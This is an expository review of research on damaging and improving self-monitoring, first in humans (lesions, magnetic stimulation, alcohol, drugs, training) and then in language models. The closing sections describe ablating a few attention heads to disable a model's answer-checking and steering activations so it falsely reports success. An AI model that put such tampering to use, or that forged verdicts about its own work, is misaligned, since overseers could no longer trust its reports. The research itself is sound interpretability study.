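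The difference shrank because, unexpectedly, correct responses also produced a negative voltage in the men with cingulate damage. The voltage after errors was much the same in all groups. People usually become more accurate after a mistake, but these men did not. So the early signal seems to matter for adjusting behaviour but not for noticing an error, at least when the error is as obvious as pressing the wrong arrow key. People seem to have more than one way to detect a slip and fewer ways to learn from it on the next trial.

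This does not show that people can detect errors without any of the anterior cingulate. The lesions were in its front part, and the voltage probably originates further back. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four patients with damage to both parts still noticed their errors. But three of them had damage mostly on one side, so the other side might have been enough to detect errors.

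### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses

Transcranial magnetic stimulation avoids some of these difficulties because the experimenter chooses which area to disrupt, the effect wears off, and the brain has little time to reorganise. A coil held against the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses that disturb activity in the brain area beneath it. In theta-burst stimulation, the coil delivers rapid bursts of pulses for 20 to 40 seconds, which researchers think suppresses activity for up to 20 minutes.

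In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported that theta-burst stimulation of both sides of the outer prefrontal cortex impaired people's monitoring of what they saw. Twenty participants judged whether a diamond had appeared to the left or right of a square and rated how clearly they had seen the shapes, while a program kept their accuracy near 75%. The researchers scored monitoring as meta-d′ minus d′, and stimulation lowered this score by about 0.4 compared with sham stimulation.

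Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried twice to replicate this. They replaced the sham with real stimulation at the crown of the head, because participants can easily tell a sham from pulses that make their face twitch. Their first experiment began with 90 volunteers in five groups, and 53 remained after exclusions. Prefrontal stimulation raised the score by 0.06 relative to the control site.

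The second experiment tested the same people repeatedly. Of the 17 people with usable data, seven had scores that changed by 0.4 or more after prefrontal stimulation. Three got worse and four improved. Six of those seven had scores that changed by at least as much after stimulation of the control site, so one person's score can evidently change this much for reasons unrelated to the prefrontal cortex. When Bor and colleagues pooled both experiments, the data were about three times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had the effect Rounis reported.

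The dispute that followed was mostly about excluding participants. Measures such as meta-d′ depend on hit and false-alarm rates and become erratic when a rate gets close to 0% or 100%, as it does for someone who calls nearly everything clear. Bor's team therefore excluded anyone with a rate below 5% or above 95%. Under this rule, Rounis would have kept only seven of twenty participants.

In 2018, Ruby, Maniscalco (who had worked on the original study) and Peters objected that the exclusions were unnecessary. Their simulations suggested that keeping all participants would not produce more false positives. Bor's first experiment did show a significant difference when no one was excluded, so they argued that it had replicated the original finding.

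Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Ruby et al*, replied that a score that no longer measures monitoring should be excluded from the analysis, whatever the effect on the error rate. They added that the difference came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group. It also disappeared when they used a test with fewer assumptions about the data, or either of two other methods of estimating meta-d′. Bor and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because a result that appears with one estimation method but not with two others is a poor basis for claiming a replication.

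But neither the original study nor Bor's experiments had enough participants to settle the question. According to Ruby's simulations, the original study had a 31% chance of detecting a real effect, and Bor's two experiments had chances of 41% and 31% after exclusions. If those figures are right, both of Bor's experiments would miss a real effect 41% of the time (0.59 × 0.69). The original positive result is also weak evidence, because that study had such a low chance of detecting a real effect.

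Later experiments, using different methods, have also found impairments. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* reports that stimulating the outer prefrontal cortex made people worse at monitoring their judgements of a face's orientation, but not of its emotion. In *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues (2021) studied how people monitor themselves before a decision. Eight people saw two clouds of moving dots and chose which one to judge. In one cloud the direction of motion was hard to see, but a correct answer always earned a reward. In the other the direction was obvious, but a correct answer earned a reward only some of the time. To choose well, people had to know how likely they were to get the hard one right.

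After stimulation of an area towards the front left of the prefrontal cortex, participants chose less well and took on more judgements that they got wrong. Their perception of the motion did not measurably change. Stimulating the crown of the head did not impair their choices. The pandemic ended data collection at eight people, so this study is even smaller than the one by Rounis.

The most precise experiment is by Cai and colleagues, in which monkeys showed their confidence by how long they waited. Two of the monkeys received a single magnetic pulse to the outer prefrontal cortex on each trial. When the pulse came 100 milliseconds after the images appeared, the monkeys no longer waited longer after correct choices than after wrong ones. Their accuracy, response times and average waiting time stayed the same, so the pulse reduced sensitivity without shifting the criterion. A pulse 100 milliseconds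 after the choice had no effect. The disrupted monkeys also began to wait longer after quick responses, which they had not done before. Perhaps they were using speed instead, as a cruder clue to whether they were right.

One pulse is far less stimulation than the 600 pulses Rounis used, but it worked only at the right moment. If the result holds up, disrupting monitoring takes little energy but requires knowing a good deal about when to intervene.

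Stimulation can also improve monitoring. Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues reported in 2016 that theta-burst stimulation at either of two prefrontal sites made people better at judging their own perception, compared with a control site. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* notes that the same group has produced such improvements more than once, and suggests that the site matters, because Rahnev stimulated further forward than Rounis did. If so, a small change in the coil's position may determine whether stimulation impairs or improves monitoring.

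That would complicate any attempt to count how often stimulation harms monitoring and how often it helps. Rounis and Bor also both used one-tailed tests, which could detect only a decline in monitoring, so an improvement of any size would have counted as no effect in those tests.

### Alcohol and the order in which abilities fail

Studies of brain lesions and magnetic stimulation cannot show whether self-monitoring is unusually fragile, because researchers chose regions they already suspected were involved in it. Damage to the visual cortex, by contrast, would ruin people's sight before their ability to judge how well they see. A fairer test would use something that affects the whole brain, such as alcohol.

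*Errors and Action Monitoring* describes a 2002 experiment in which Richard Ridderinkhof and colleagues gave people low doses of alcohol before a task with conflicting responses. Accuracy did not change, and at the lowest dose responses slowed only from 352 to 360 milliseconds. But the error-related negativity shrank, and people stopped adjusting after their mistakes. The brain's responses to the stimuli did not change, so alcohol had not weakened every brain signal. According to *Advances in Electrophysiological Research*, several other studies found a smaller error-related negativity after drinking.

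At these doses, then, some part of monitoring fails before the ability it monitors. That part may not be error detection, because Maier's patients had a small error-related negativity and did not adjust after mistakes, yet still knew when they had made one. Drinkers with the same two symptoms may know too. The comparison is also between a voltage and an error rate, and the voltage may be the more sensitive measure.

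Alcohol can also impair performance on the task itself. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* cites an experiment in which intoxicated people became slower and less accurate on Stroop trials where the word named a different color from its ink, but not on trials where the two matched. In *Theta Oscillations Are Sensitive to Both Early and Late Conflict Processing Stages*, alcohol weakened the anterior cingulate's response to conflict from its earliest stage. On trials with conflict, control is part of doing the task, so a failure of control shows up as a wrong answer.

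Self-monitoring also gets worse when a task is more demanding. People correct a smaller share of their slips when the stimulus suggests two conflicting responses, and *Errors and Action Monitoring* reports that the drop is much larger when they have to hurry. *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity* found that people became worse at monitoring their own performance on a visual task when they had to manipulate information in memory at the same time.

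Monitoring could fail first because it has more stages, even if none of them is especially fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering takes two stages, checking the answer takes five, and each stage works 95% of the time. If a drink lowers every stage to 90%, the success rate for answering falls from 90% to 81%, while the rate for checking falls from 77% to 59%. Checking loses twice as many percentage points, although the alcohol harmed every stage equally. The same would be true of any ability with many stages, whether or not it involves monitoring.

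### Improvement after damage

Surgeons sometimes treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder with cingulotomy, which damages part of the anterior cingulate, when other treatments have failed. A review of these operations, *Cognitive outcomes following functional neurosurgery in refractory OCD patients*, found that cognition generally improved, especially planning and flexible control, although the studies are few. Patients got better at a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning and they have to notice the change from their mistakes. If the anterior cingulate were essential to self-monitoring, one would expect the operation to impair their monitoring.

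The review offers an explanation that resembles the inhibition argument. In people with this disorder, the anterior cingulate may be overactive and keep signalling danger after the danger has passed or when there was none. Someone who checks the stove twenty times is self-checking too much. Removing part of this region could reduce the false alarms and let the person respond to real errors.

If that is right, the operation may help mainly by raising an abnormally low criterion, and a healthy person would have no reason to expect the same benefit. Patients may also do better on a second card-sorting test because they have seen it before, which is the objection van Steenbergen and colleagues raised against the evidence of harm. They may also concentrate better once their obsessions have faded.

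### What a lesion costs

Lesion studies are small because suitable patients are rare. In *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026) recruited from several hospital departments and analysed 68 people with frontal strokes. Only 17 had damage to the anterior cingulate, since strokes confined to the artery that supplies it are uncommon. The researchers were looking for a weaker brain response to feedback about success, and their evidence for it came largely from six people with damage in one part of the right side. They found no comparable effect on the left, where at most three patients' lesions overlapped, too few for their analysis.

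Strokes and tumours also don't stop at the boundaries of a brain region. Several of the patients with poor self-monitoring on the dot task had also lost some of the white matter that connects the prefrontal cortex to other areas, so the lost connections may have mattered as much as the lost cortex. In the first week after a stroke, headaches and fatigue can lower anyone's scores. After six months, the brain may have compensated for the damage, so late testing tends to understate the lesion's original effect.

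A lesion is also a larger intervention than its short description suggests. The anterior prefrontal patients in the study by Fleming and colleagues had lost a median of 50 cubic centimetres of tissue, roughly 4% of a typical brain, yet they still monitored their memory normally and their perception at about half the usual efficiency. The temporal lobe patients had lost 45 cubic centimetres with no clear effect on monitoring. Given the amount of tissue lost, human self-monitoring looks fairly robust. Nobody has established the smallest lesion that would disable it, and these cases don't show how much damage a deliberate attempt would need, because the patients' doctors were trying to do as little harm as possible.

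## Drugs, training and electrical stimulation: attempts to improve human self-monitoring

Someone can get better at a task without getting better at knowing when they are wrong. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people who practised a visual task became more accurate and more confident, but their confidence was no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Most trials of cognitive enhancers measure only performance, so they provide at most indirect evidence about self-monitoring.

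### Stimulants in healthy adults

The drugs that healthy people most often take to think better are the prescription stimulants methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, both prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled placebo-controlled studies of single doses in people who were not short of sleep. The effects below are in standard deviations.

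| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Abilities that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating of memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None detected | None |

An effect of 0.21 would take an average person from the 50th to the 58th percentile. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an earlier estimate of 1.4 for methylphenidate, which now looks far too high. Weak doses can't easily explain the small effects, because Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose in each study and the results closest to the drug's peak in the blood. However, they could not get the data they needed from 23 studies.

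Inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, is part of cognitive control and comes closest to self-checking. But these tests did not measure whether people noticed their own errors. The little evidence on this is unfavourable. According to Roberts and colleagues, a 2010 review of methylphenidate and modafinil concluded that the drugs may lead people to overestimate their own performance.

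Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task than most studies. Forty people were given items of different weights and values and had to choose the most valuable selection that fit within a knapsack's weight limit. Each person did this on four days, once on each of the three drugs and once on a placebo. Participants found the best selection about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, but the average value of their selections was slightly lower on the drugs.

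They also worked harder for this result. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine also made people move more items in and out of the knapsack, and each move added less value on all three drugs. Their first full knapsack shared fewer items with the best one, which suggests they were searching less systematically.

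Much of this task consists of noticing and revising poor selections, so the stimulants seem to have made people revise more, but not better. The prompt that urged Llama 3 8B to look for mistakes had a similar effect. Bowman and colleagues did not report confidence ratings, though, so it is unclear whether people knew that their extra effort was achieving little.

### The inverted U

A common explanation for such small and uneven effects is that performance follows an inverted U, peaking at a moderate level of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, and falling when there is too little or too much. A dose that helps someone who starts with low dopamine will therefore harm someone whose level is already near or above the best one.

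A simple curve with this shape is

score = 100 − 4(x − 5)²,

where x is the dopamine level in invented units and the peak is at 5. The table shows what happens when five people take a drug that adds two units.

| Level before the drug | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 84 | +48 |
| 3 | 84 | 100 | +16 |
| 4 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 84 | −16 |
| 6 | 96 | 64 | −32 |

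The average change is +3.2 points, so a trial that reported only the average would make the drug look slightly helpful and hide one person's 48-point gain and another's 32-point loss. The curve also shows why gains are small near the peak. Someone who starts at 4 can gain at most four points, and only with half the dose, while someone who starts at 1 gains 28 points from that half dose.

The curve's flat top also limits damage. For a person at the peak, moving one unit in either direction lowers the score by only four points, while moving three units lowers it by 36. An inverted U therefore explains why a healthy brain is hard to improve, but it does not imply that a small disturbance will do much harm.

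Bowman and colleagues found a pattern that partly fits this account. People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. For methylphenidate the correlation was −0.43. Chance alone would bring the correlation towards zero, not below it, but it could explain part of the pattern, because someone who does unusually well on one day will usually do less well on another.

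Other results in the same experiment are harder to reconcile with a single dopamine curve. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine both raise dopamine, so they should help the same people, yet those who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. Standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time also did not predict who would benefit. Bowman and colleagues suggest instead that the reversal arose because the drugs made everyone's search more random, which most harmed the people who had been searching well, while weaker performers gained from spending more time.

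The inverted U is also hard to refute unless researchers measure each person's dopamine level before giving the drug. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*, people took tyrosine, which the body uses to make dopamine. On average, it did not make them value a demanding memory task more. The same average could result if tyrosine affected nobody, or if it made some people more willing to do the task and others less.

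### Drugs tested on self-monitoring itself

Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, measured monitoring directly. They gave 20 people a placebo, 20 propranolol and 20 amisulpride. Propranolol blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical signal involved in arousal and stress, and amisulpride blocks some of the receptors for dopamine. Everyone then watched a cloud of 1,100 moving dots for a quarter of a second, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. A program adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy similar.

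The propranolol group's metacognitive sensitivity was 1.26 standard deviations higher than the placebo group's, a difference six times the overall effect of methylphenidate on performance. The propranolol group's perception was no better, and their average confidence was about the same. They were less confident than the placebo group when they were wrong and equally confident when they were right, whereas a stricter criterion would have lowered their confidence in both cases.

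Propranolol blocks noradrenaline's signal, so this improvement is what one would expect if noradrenaline limits self-monitoring. Hauser and colleagues suggest that a mistake may trigger a burst of noradrenaline, which interrupts what the brain is doing so that it can attend to something new. The interruption may erase the evidence that the person would have used to judge the answer. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure such bursts. They also acknowledge that people may have monitored themselves better because of propranolol's effects on the heart and the rest of the body.

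The result has not held up well. In *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people the same dose of propranolol on one day, and a placebo and L-DOPA (which raises dopamine) on others. The participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. This time propranolol seemed to make monitoring worse, with an 81% probability in the statistical model that it had lowered metacognitive efficiency.

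That is weak evidence of harm, since a drug with no effect would fairly often produce a figure at least that far from 50%. Ershadmanesh and colleagues also report that efficiency fell in all 30 people, but their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so the 30 estimates are not independent. Their results are better evidence against a large improvement than for a decline.

Several differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict. Ershadmanesh and colleagues gave the dot task last, after another task that took well over an hour, and suggest that people may have been less aroused by then. If noradrenaline also has an inverted U, blocking it could help people who are too aroused and harm people who are not aroused enough. This explanation is plausible, but the two results give it little support because it would fit either result equally well. A simpler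 possibility is that the first experiment, with 20 people per group, overestimated the effect.

Drugs that act on dopamine have mostly had no clear effect on self-monitoring. In Hauser's experiment, blocking dopamine with amisulpride did not change monitoring, and the data were about three times as likely if the drug had no effect as if it had one. Raising dopamine with L-DOPA had no clear effect either. Ershadmanesh and colleagues cite one study in which haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, impaired people's monitoring of their memory. None of the three drugs clearly improved monitoring, but three drugs tested on different tasks are too few to tell whether dopamine drugs can only make it worse.

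### Training people to judge their own answers

Training should work if people only lack feedback about their confidence. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had 61 people complete ten online sessions, which took about five hours and earned each person around $41. The main task was to pick the brighter of two images and rate confidence from 1 to 4. During the middle eight sessions, which were for training, 29 people earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, while the other 32 earned points for the difficulty level they reached. A program kept everyone's accuracy at about 75%.

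The confidence group's score for each answer was

1 − (a − p)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of being right that the rating stood for: 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This score rose in the group that trained on confidence and fell slightly in the other. It also rose on a memory task that neither group had trained on.

But people can raise this score without getting better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 2 scores an average of 0.75 × 5/9 + 0.25 × 8/9 = 0.64. If they switch to giving every answer a 3, their average rises to 0.81, although their ratings still don't indicate which answers are wrong.

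Carpenter and colleagues therefore also measured metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that compares a person with an ideal self-judge. Efficiency also improved, although the evidence that this gain carried over to memory was inconclusive. Average confidence rose sharply in the first training session, while efficiency appeared to rise more gradually. In their simulations, a general increase in confidence raised the points score but lowered efficiency, so they concluded that the training had both improved sensitivity and shifted the criterion.

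Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, disputed this. They reanalysed the data and found that most of the gain in efficiency came between the first session and the second, with no significant improvement after that. When training started, people also began to earn rewards, and the meaning of the confidence scale changed. In a choice between two images, a guess is right half the time, so a person would naturally use 1 to mean "I'm guessing". The new scoring rule treated 1 as "I'm certainly wrong". This left people with little use for the low ratings, and Rouy and colleagues argue that it is easier to use two ratings consistently than four.

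They then repeated the training with the same rewards and the same scale in all ten sessions. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect on efficiency as if it had one. Their study had its own weaknesses. It included only 18 people, because they had planned to stop once the evidence was strong enough in either direction, and it compared them with the control group from the original experiment. Their efficiency was also somewhat higher at the start than that of the original training group, so they may have had less room to improve. Carpenter and colleagues had found that people who began with poor calibration gained the most.

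The results of the largest experiments are consistent with the replication. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested 443 people for one day and another 75 for seven days, with 500 trials a day. Half of them learned after every trial whether their answer was right. This feedback did not improve metacognitive sensitivity in either experiment, but it did bring people's average confidence closer to their actual ability. The experiments do not test Carpenter's method directly, because the feedback was about people's answers rather than their confidence. But someone who rates their confidence and then sees "wrong" still has the information needed to learn to rate it better.

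Feedback therefore seems to move the criterion easily and sensitivity hardly at all. Meditation may do more for sensitivity, since Rouy and colleagues cite a study in which two weeks of it improved people's monitoring of their memory. Still, a few hours of feedback are enough to improve the criterion, and that is useful. A nurse who is too sure of every dose calculation would catch more mistakes by checking more of them, even without knowing which were most likely to be wrong.

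### Electrical stimulation

Researchers have also tried to improve monitoring by passing a weak alternating current through the scalp at the same frequency as a natural brain rhythm, to strengthen that rhythm. Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2021), in *Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making*, targeted the very front of the prefrontal cortex, the region that Fleming's patients with poor monitoring had lost. They used 5 cycles a second, a rhythm that earlier work had linked to metacognition.

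The 37 participants chose between a small sum of money now and a larger one later, such as 8 Swiss francs today or 10 in 20 days, then rated their confidence that they had chosen well. These choices have no right answer, so the researchers used them to estimate how much each person valued delayed money. Someone with good self-knowledge should be confident when one option is clearly worth more to them and unsure when the two are close in value.

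Each person received the 5-cycle current, a control current at 80 cycles a second, and a sham in which the current stopped after 15 seconds. The 5-cycle current strengthened the link between confidence and the clarity of people's preferences more than either comparison did, without changing average confidence. The control current also strengthened this link relative to the sham, by a little under half as much as the 5-cycle current did, so part of the improvement may come from stimulation in general, which can make people see flickering lights.

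The experiment had no control site elsewhere on the head, so it does not show that the front of the brain was responsible. It also measured how well people know their own preferences, and someone could be good at that but bad at catching arithmetic mistakes.

Magnetic stimulation has improved people's monitoring of their perception when researchers used it to disrupt this same region. If strengthening and disrupting a region both improve monitoring, then calling a method "enhancing" or "disruptive" does not predict its effect. Soutschek and colleagues respond that magnetic pulses to the forehead are unpleasant and that the earlier studies did not correct for the difference in discomfort between sites. Discomfort might have made people more careful, but it seems less likely to have made them better judges of their own answers.

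A much smaller experiment shows how hard it can be to separate monitoring from performance. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulation in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Changes Subjective Evaluation of Percepts*, applied magnetic pulses to the outer prefrontal cortex of five people while they watched coloured dots. The share of answers they called guesses rose from about 9 in 32 to 26 in 32. Sham pulses and pulses to the crown of the head had no such effect. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the pulses had changed how people evaluated what they saw but not their perception, because confident answers were still right about 82% of the time and guesses about 34%. But if both figures stayed the same while most answers became guesses, overall accuracy must have fallen from about 68% to 43%. In that case the pulses had impaired perception, and people were right to feel less sure.

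### Comparing damage with improvement

The evidence that brain damage impairs self-monitoring is stronger than the evidence that any drug, training or electrical stimulation improves it. The clearest improvement from a drug did not replicate, and the clearest improvement from training disappeared when the experiment was repeated with better controls. At first sight, this supports the view that self-monitoring is easier to damage than to improve.

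However, it compares removing a large piece of brain with taking a tablet or practising for a few hours. A fairer comparison would include only brief, reversible interventions, and among those the difference is much less clear. The best-known finding that magnetic pulses impair monitoring failed to replicate, and other stimulation studies have found improvements. Most of these experiments, whether they tested for impairment or improvement, had fewer than 40 participants in each condition. Alcohol is the best candidate for an easy and reliable way to impair self-monitoring, although people who have been drinking may still notice their mistakes.

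There is also more room to worsen self-monitoring than to improve it, because healthy people already monitor their perception nearly as well as an ideal observer would. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting people who monitor themselves poorly, but they would then be testing treatment more than enhancement.

The sizes of interventions are harder to compare than the sizes of their effects. A surgeon can measure a lesion by its volume, and cells outside it keep working, at least at first, but a drug reaches the whole brain and changes how strongly one kind of signal acts. Even two drugs are hard to compare. Hauser and colleagues note that 400 milligrams of sulpiride, a close relative of amisulpride, occupies about 28% of one type of dopamine receptor, but they found no such measurements for a single dose of amisulpride or for propranolol. They could not say whether they had blocked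 noradrenaline more or less thoroughly than dopamine, so the different results may partly reflect different effective doses.

Ways of improving and damaging self-monitoring can be compared by price, but the comparison is misleading. Brain surgery costs far more than a course of training, which would suggest that self-monitoring is cheaper to improve than to damage, yet a few drinks also impair it and cost less than either. A proper test would raise and lower the same chemical signal by equal amounts in the same people, and use brain scans to confirm that the amounts were equal. Hauser and colleagues only blocked noradrenaline and dopamine, while Ershadmanesh and colleagues blocked one and raised the other, so neither experiment both raised and lowered the same signal.

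## Damaging a language model's self-checking: removed components and random disturbance

A researcher can switch off one component of a language model, rerun the same problems and then restore the component exactly, which a surgeon can't do with a brain. Experiments on models can therefore find much smaller lesions that disable self-checking than studies of patients could.

### Removing the parts that recognise a right answer

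In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model receives three or four numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it can multiply 40 by 14 and divide by 20. Training rewarded right answers and a fixed format, and the model learned to try one combination after another, marking each "(this works)" or "(not 28)". This consistent pattern let the researchers study the model's internal state just before each verdict.

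The researchers searched for the source of the verdict from both ends. Starting from the output, they trained probes to tell from the activation whether an attempt had reached the target. After the first few layers, the probes were usually right more than 90% of the time. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 output vectors most similar to the probe's direction for a solved puzzle. An output vector is a fixed pattern that one small unit adds to the activation when it is active. Many of the selected vectors made words such as "success" more likely. Setting all the selected vectors, which were under 1% of the total, to zero weakened the verdict by lowering the probability of "this" from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures), but "this" was still the most likely next word.

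The analysis started from the input, with attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. To judge an attempt, the model has to compare it with the target, which is in the prompt. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just reached it.

The researchers then took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and marked as solved, and switched heads off whenever it was about to give a verdict. With all 33 off, the model almost always failed to accept its correct answer. To find a smaller set, they scored each head by how strongly its weights would activate the "success" vectors, and removed heads one at a time in that order. Removing three heads, all in the same layer, was enough to cause the failure.

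The damaged model kept checking, but it marked right answers as wrong and went on searching indefinitely. This is probably because most attempts at these puzzles fail, so "not" is the best guess when information about the target is missing.

The test could only detect harm, because the undamaged model had accepted a right answer in all 300 cases. A model that had merely begun rejecting answers too readily would also have failed it. Better evidence that the model lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is that the removed heads carry the target number, which the model needs to check its attempt.

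### What the removal proves

Ablation shows that a model cannot do something without the removed parts, as long as the rest stays the same. Lee and colleagues showed this for the three heads as a group. The three heads are not sufficient on their own, since other components have to do the arithmetic and turn the comparison into a word.

Other ways of ranking the heads led to six more sets, of 6 to 17 heads each, whose removal also disabled verification. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found a critical component, not the whole circuit. One head is in all seven sets, and four of the six additional sets contain all of the original three heads, so the sets are weak evidence that the model has many separate points of failure.

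Before the model's training on the puzzle, removing all 33 heads still disabled verification nearly every time, but removing only the three worked less often than it did after training. Training seems to have concentrated an existing ability in a few heads.

In a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, the smallest set the researchers found had 351 of 1,920 heads, or 18%, compared with 0.5% in the puzzle model. Even with those heads disabled, the larger model usually recovered. It marked a right answer as wrong, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. The general model therefore seems to have redundant checks, whereas the small specialist's self-checking can fail when one part is disabled. The comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers located the larger model's heads with a probe transferred from the small one. A better search might find a smaller set.

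Countdown is also unusually easy to check, because the prompt gives the target number. Someone who asks a model for a proof or a diagnosis usually can't specify what the right result looks like. Lee and colleagues suspect that models use similar internal states when they check answers against general knowledge, but did not test this.

### Forging a verdict

In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues added the probe's direction for a solved puzzle to the activations in the later layers. The model then reported success without having solved the puzzle. Given the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and a target of 46, it reached 52, wrote that it had found the answer and submitted it.

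The first combination the model tried on that puzzle, 87 − 38 − 3, was a solution, but the model miscalculated the result as 113 and moved on. A real check would have caught the error, but the steering only made the model accept a different, wrong answer. In another example, where the target was 68, the steered model stopped at 66 and then submitted a formula containing 32, a number it had not been given. In a third, it declared a wrong result correct and then resumed searching. These three examples were hand-picked, so they show that steering can produce a false verdict but not how often it does. Steering in the opposite direction can make the model deny that it has found a solution.

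Some invented numbers show how forging a verdict differs from checking. Suppose the model writes "this works" when an internal score is above zero.

| | Score for right attempts | Score for wrong attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Push towards success | +5 | +1 | 4 |
| Push towards failure | −1 | −5 | 4 |
| Heads removed | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The two pushes shift the model's criterion for judging an answer correct, while removing the heads destroys its sensitivity to whether the answer is correct. All three make the verdict useless because the model now gives the same verdict whatever the answer. To improve the check, an intervention has to increase that sensitivity, which requires information about the particular attempt that a fixed vector doesn't contain.

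This is one reason why disabling a check can take less work than enabling one. An exception is a model that already separates right answers from wrong ones but accepts both. If it scores right answers +5 and wrong answers +1, subtracting 3 from every score would repair the check.

### A check that happens too early

Sometimes the information a check needs is already in the model, but in the wrong place. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four small models judge solutions to word problems such as adding 5 apples and 8 apples. Some solutions contradicted themselves, for example by stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and then concluding that Jane has 13 apples. The models judged these fairly well. The researchers paired each faulty solution with a correct version, and the average share of pairs in which a model judged both correctly ranged from 59% to 99%.

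When a solution gave 16 both times, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of pairs correctly. The other three models also had great difficulty, although all four could do the sums without a mistake.

The researchers traced the failure to what they call consistency heads, which respond when the digits in two places match. These heads are in the lower and middle layers, but the models compute the sum mostly in the higher ones, so the comparison is over before the right answer is available. Much like the Countdown model, these models checked whether two numbers in the text agreed, not whether either was right.

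In the first of two interventions, Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the output of six consistency heads with output recorded on a problem where the numbers disagreed, and the model began to report errors. The error signal was again copied in rather than computed from the solutions being checked, although it happened to be correct because those solutions were wrong.

Their other intervention had a larger effect. They added the activation from layer 22, where the sum is available, back in at layer 1. Accuracy on the consistent errors rose by around 81 percentage points, and the model still caught most of the errors it had caught before. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this addition differs for each problem because it comes from the model's own work on that problem, so it can increase the difference between right and wrong solutions. How much of the gain is better sensitivity also depends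 on whether the model still accepts right solutions with the same addition.

Enabling a check took one addition to the model, about as small a change as removing a few attention heads. Finding that change required a detailed analysis of the model's circuits, and the example covers only sums of two single-digit numbers.

### How models compensate for removed parts

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The 2024 paper found this repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely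 from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

Removing one part at a time hides a model's weak points because other parts compensate for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an old model, by how much they mattered. Eight known backup heads ranked near the bottom while the main heads were in place, but near the top once the main heads were removed. Lee and colleagues partly avoided this problem by removing heads cumulatively.

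The parts that seem to compensate for damage may not be reacting to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models as they judged factual statements true or false, a task that resembles the last step of a self-check. In each model, one or two neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Many later components counteracted these neurons all the time, in proportion to the strength of their signal.

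Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a score and a later component subtracts 30% of whatever the neuron adds, for a net effect of 7. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The difference of 3 can look like repair, even though no backup has switched on. Of 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it.

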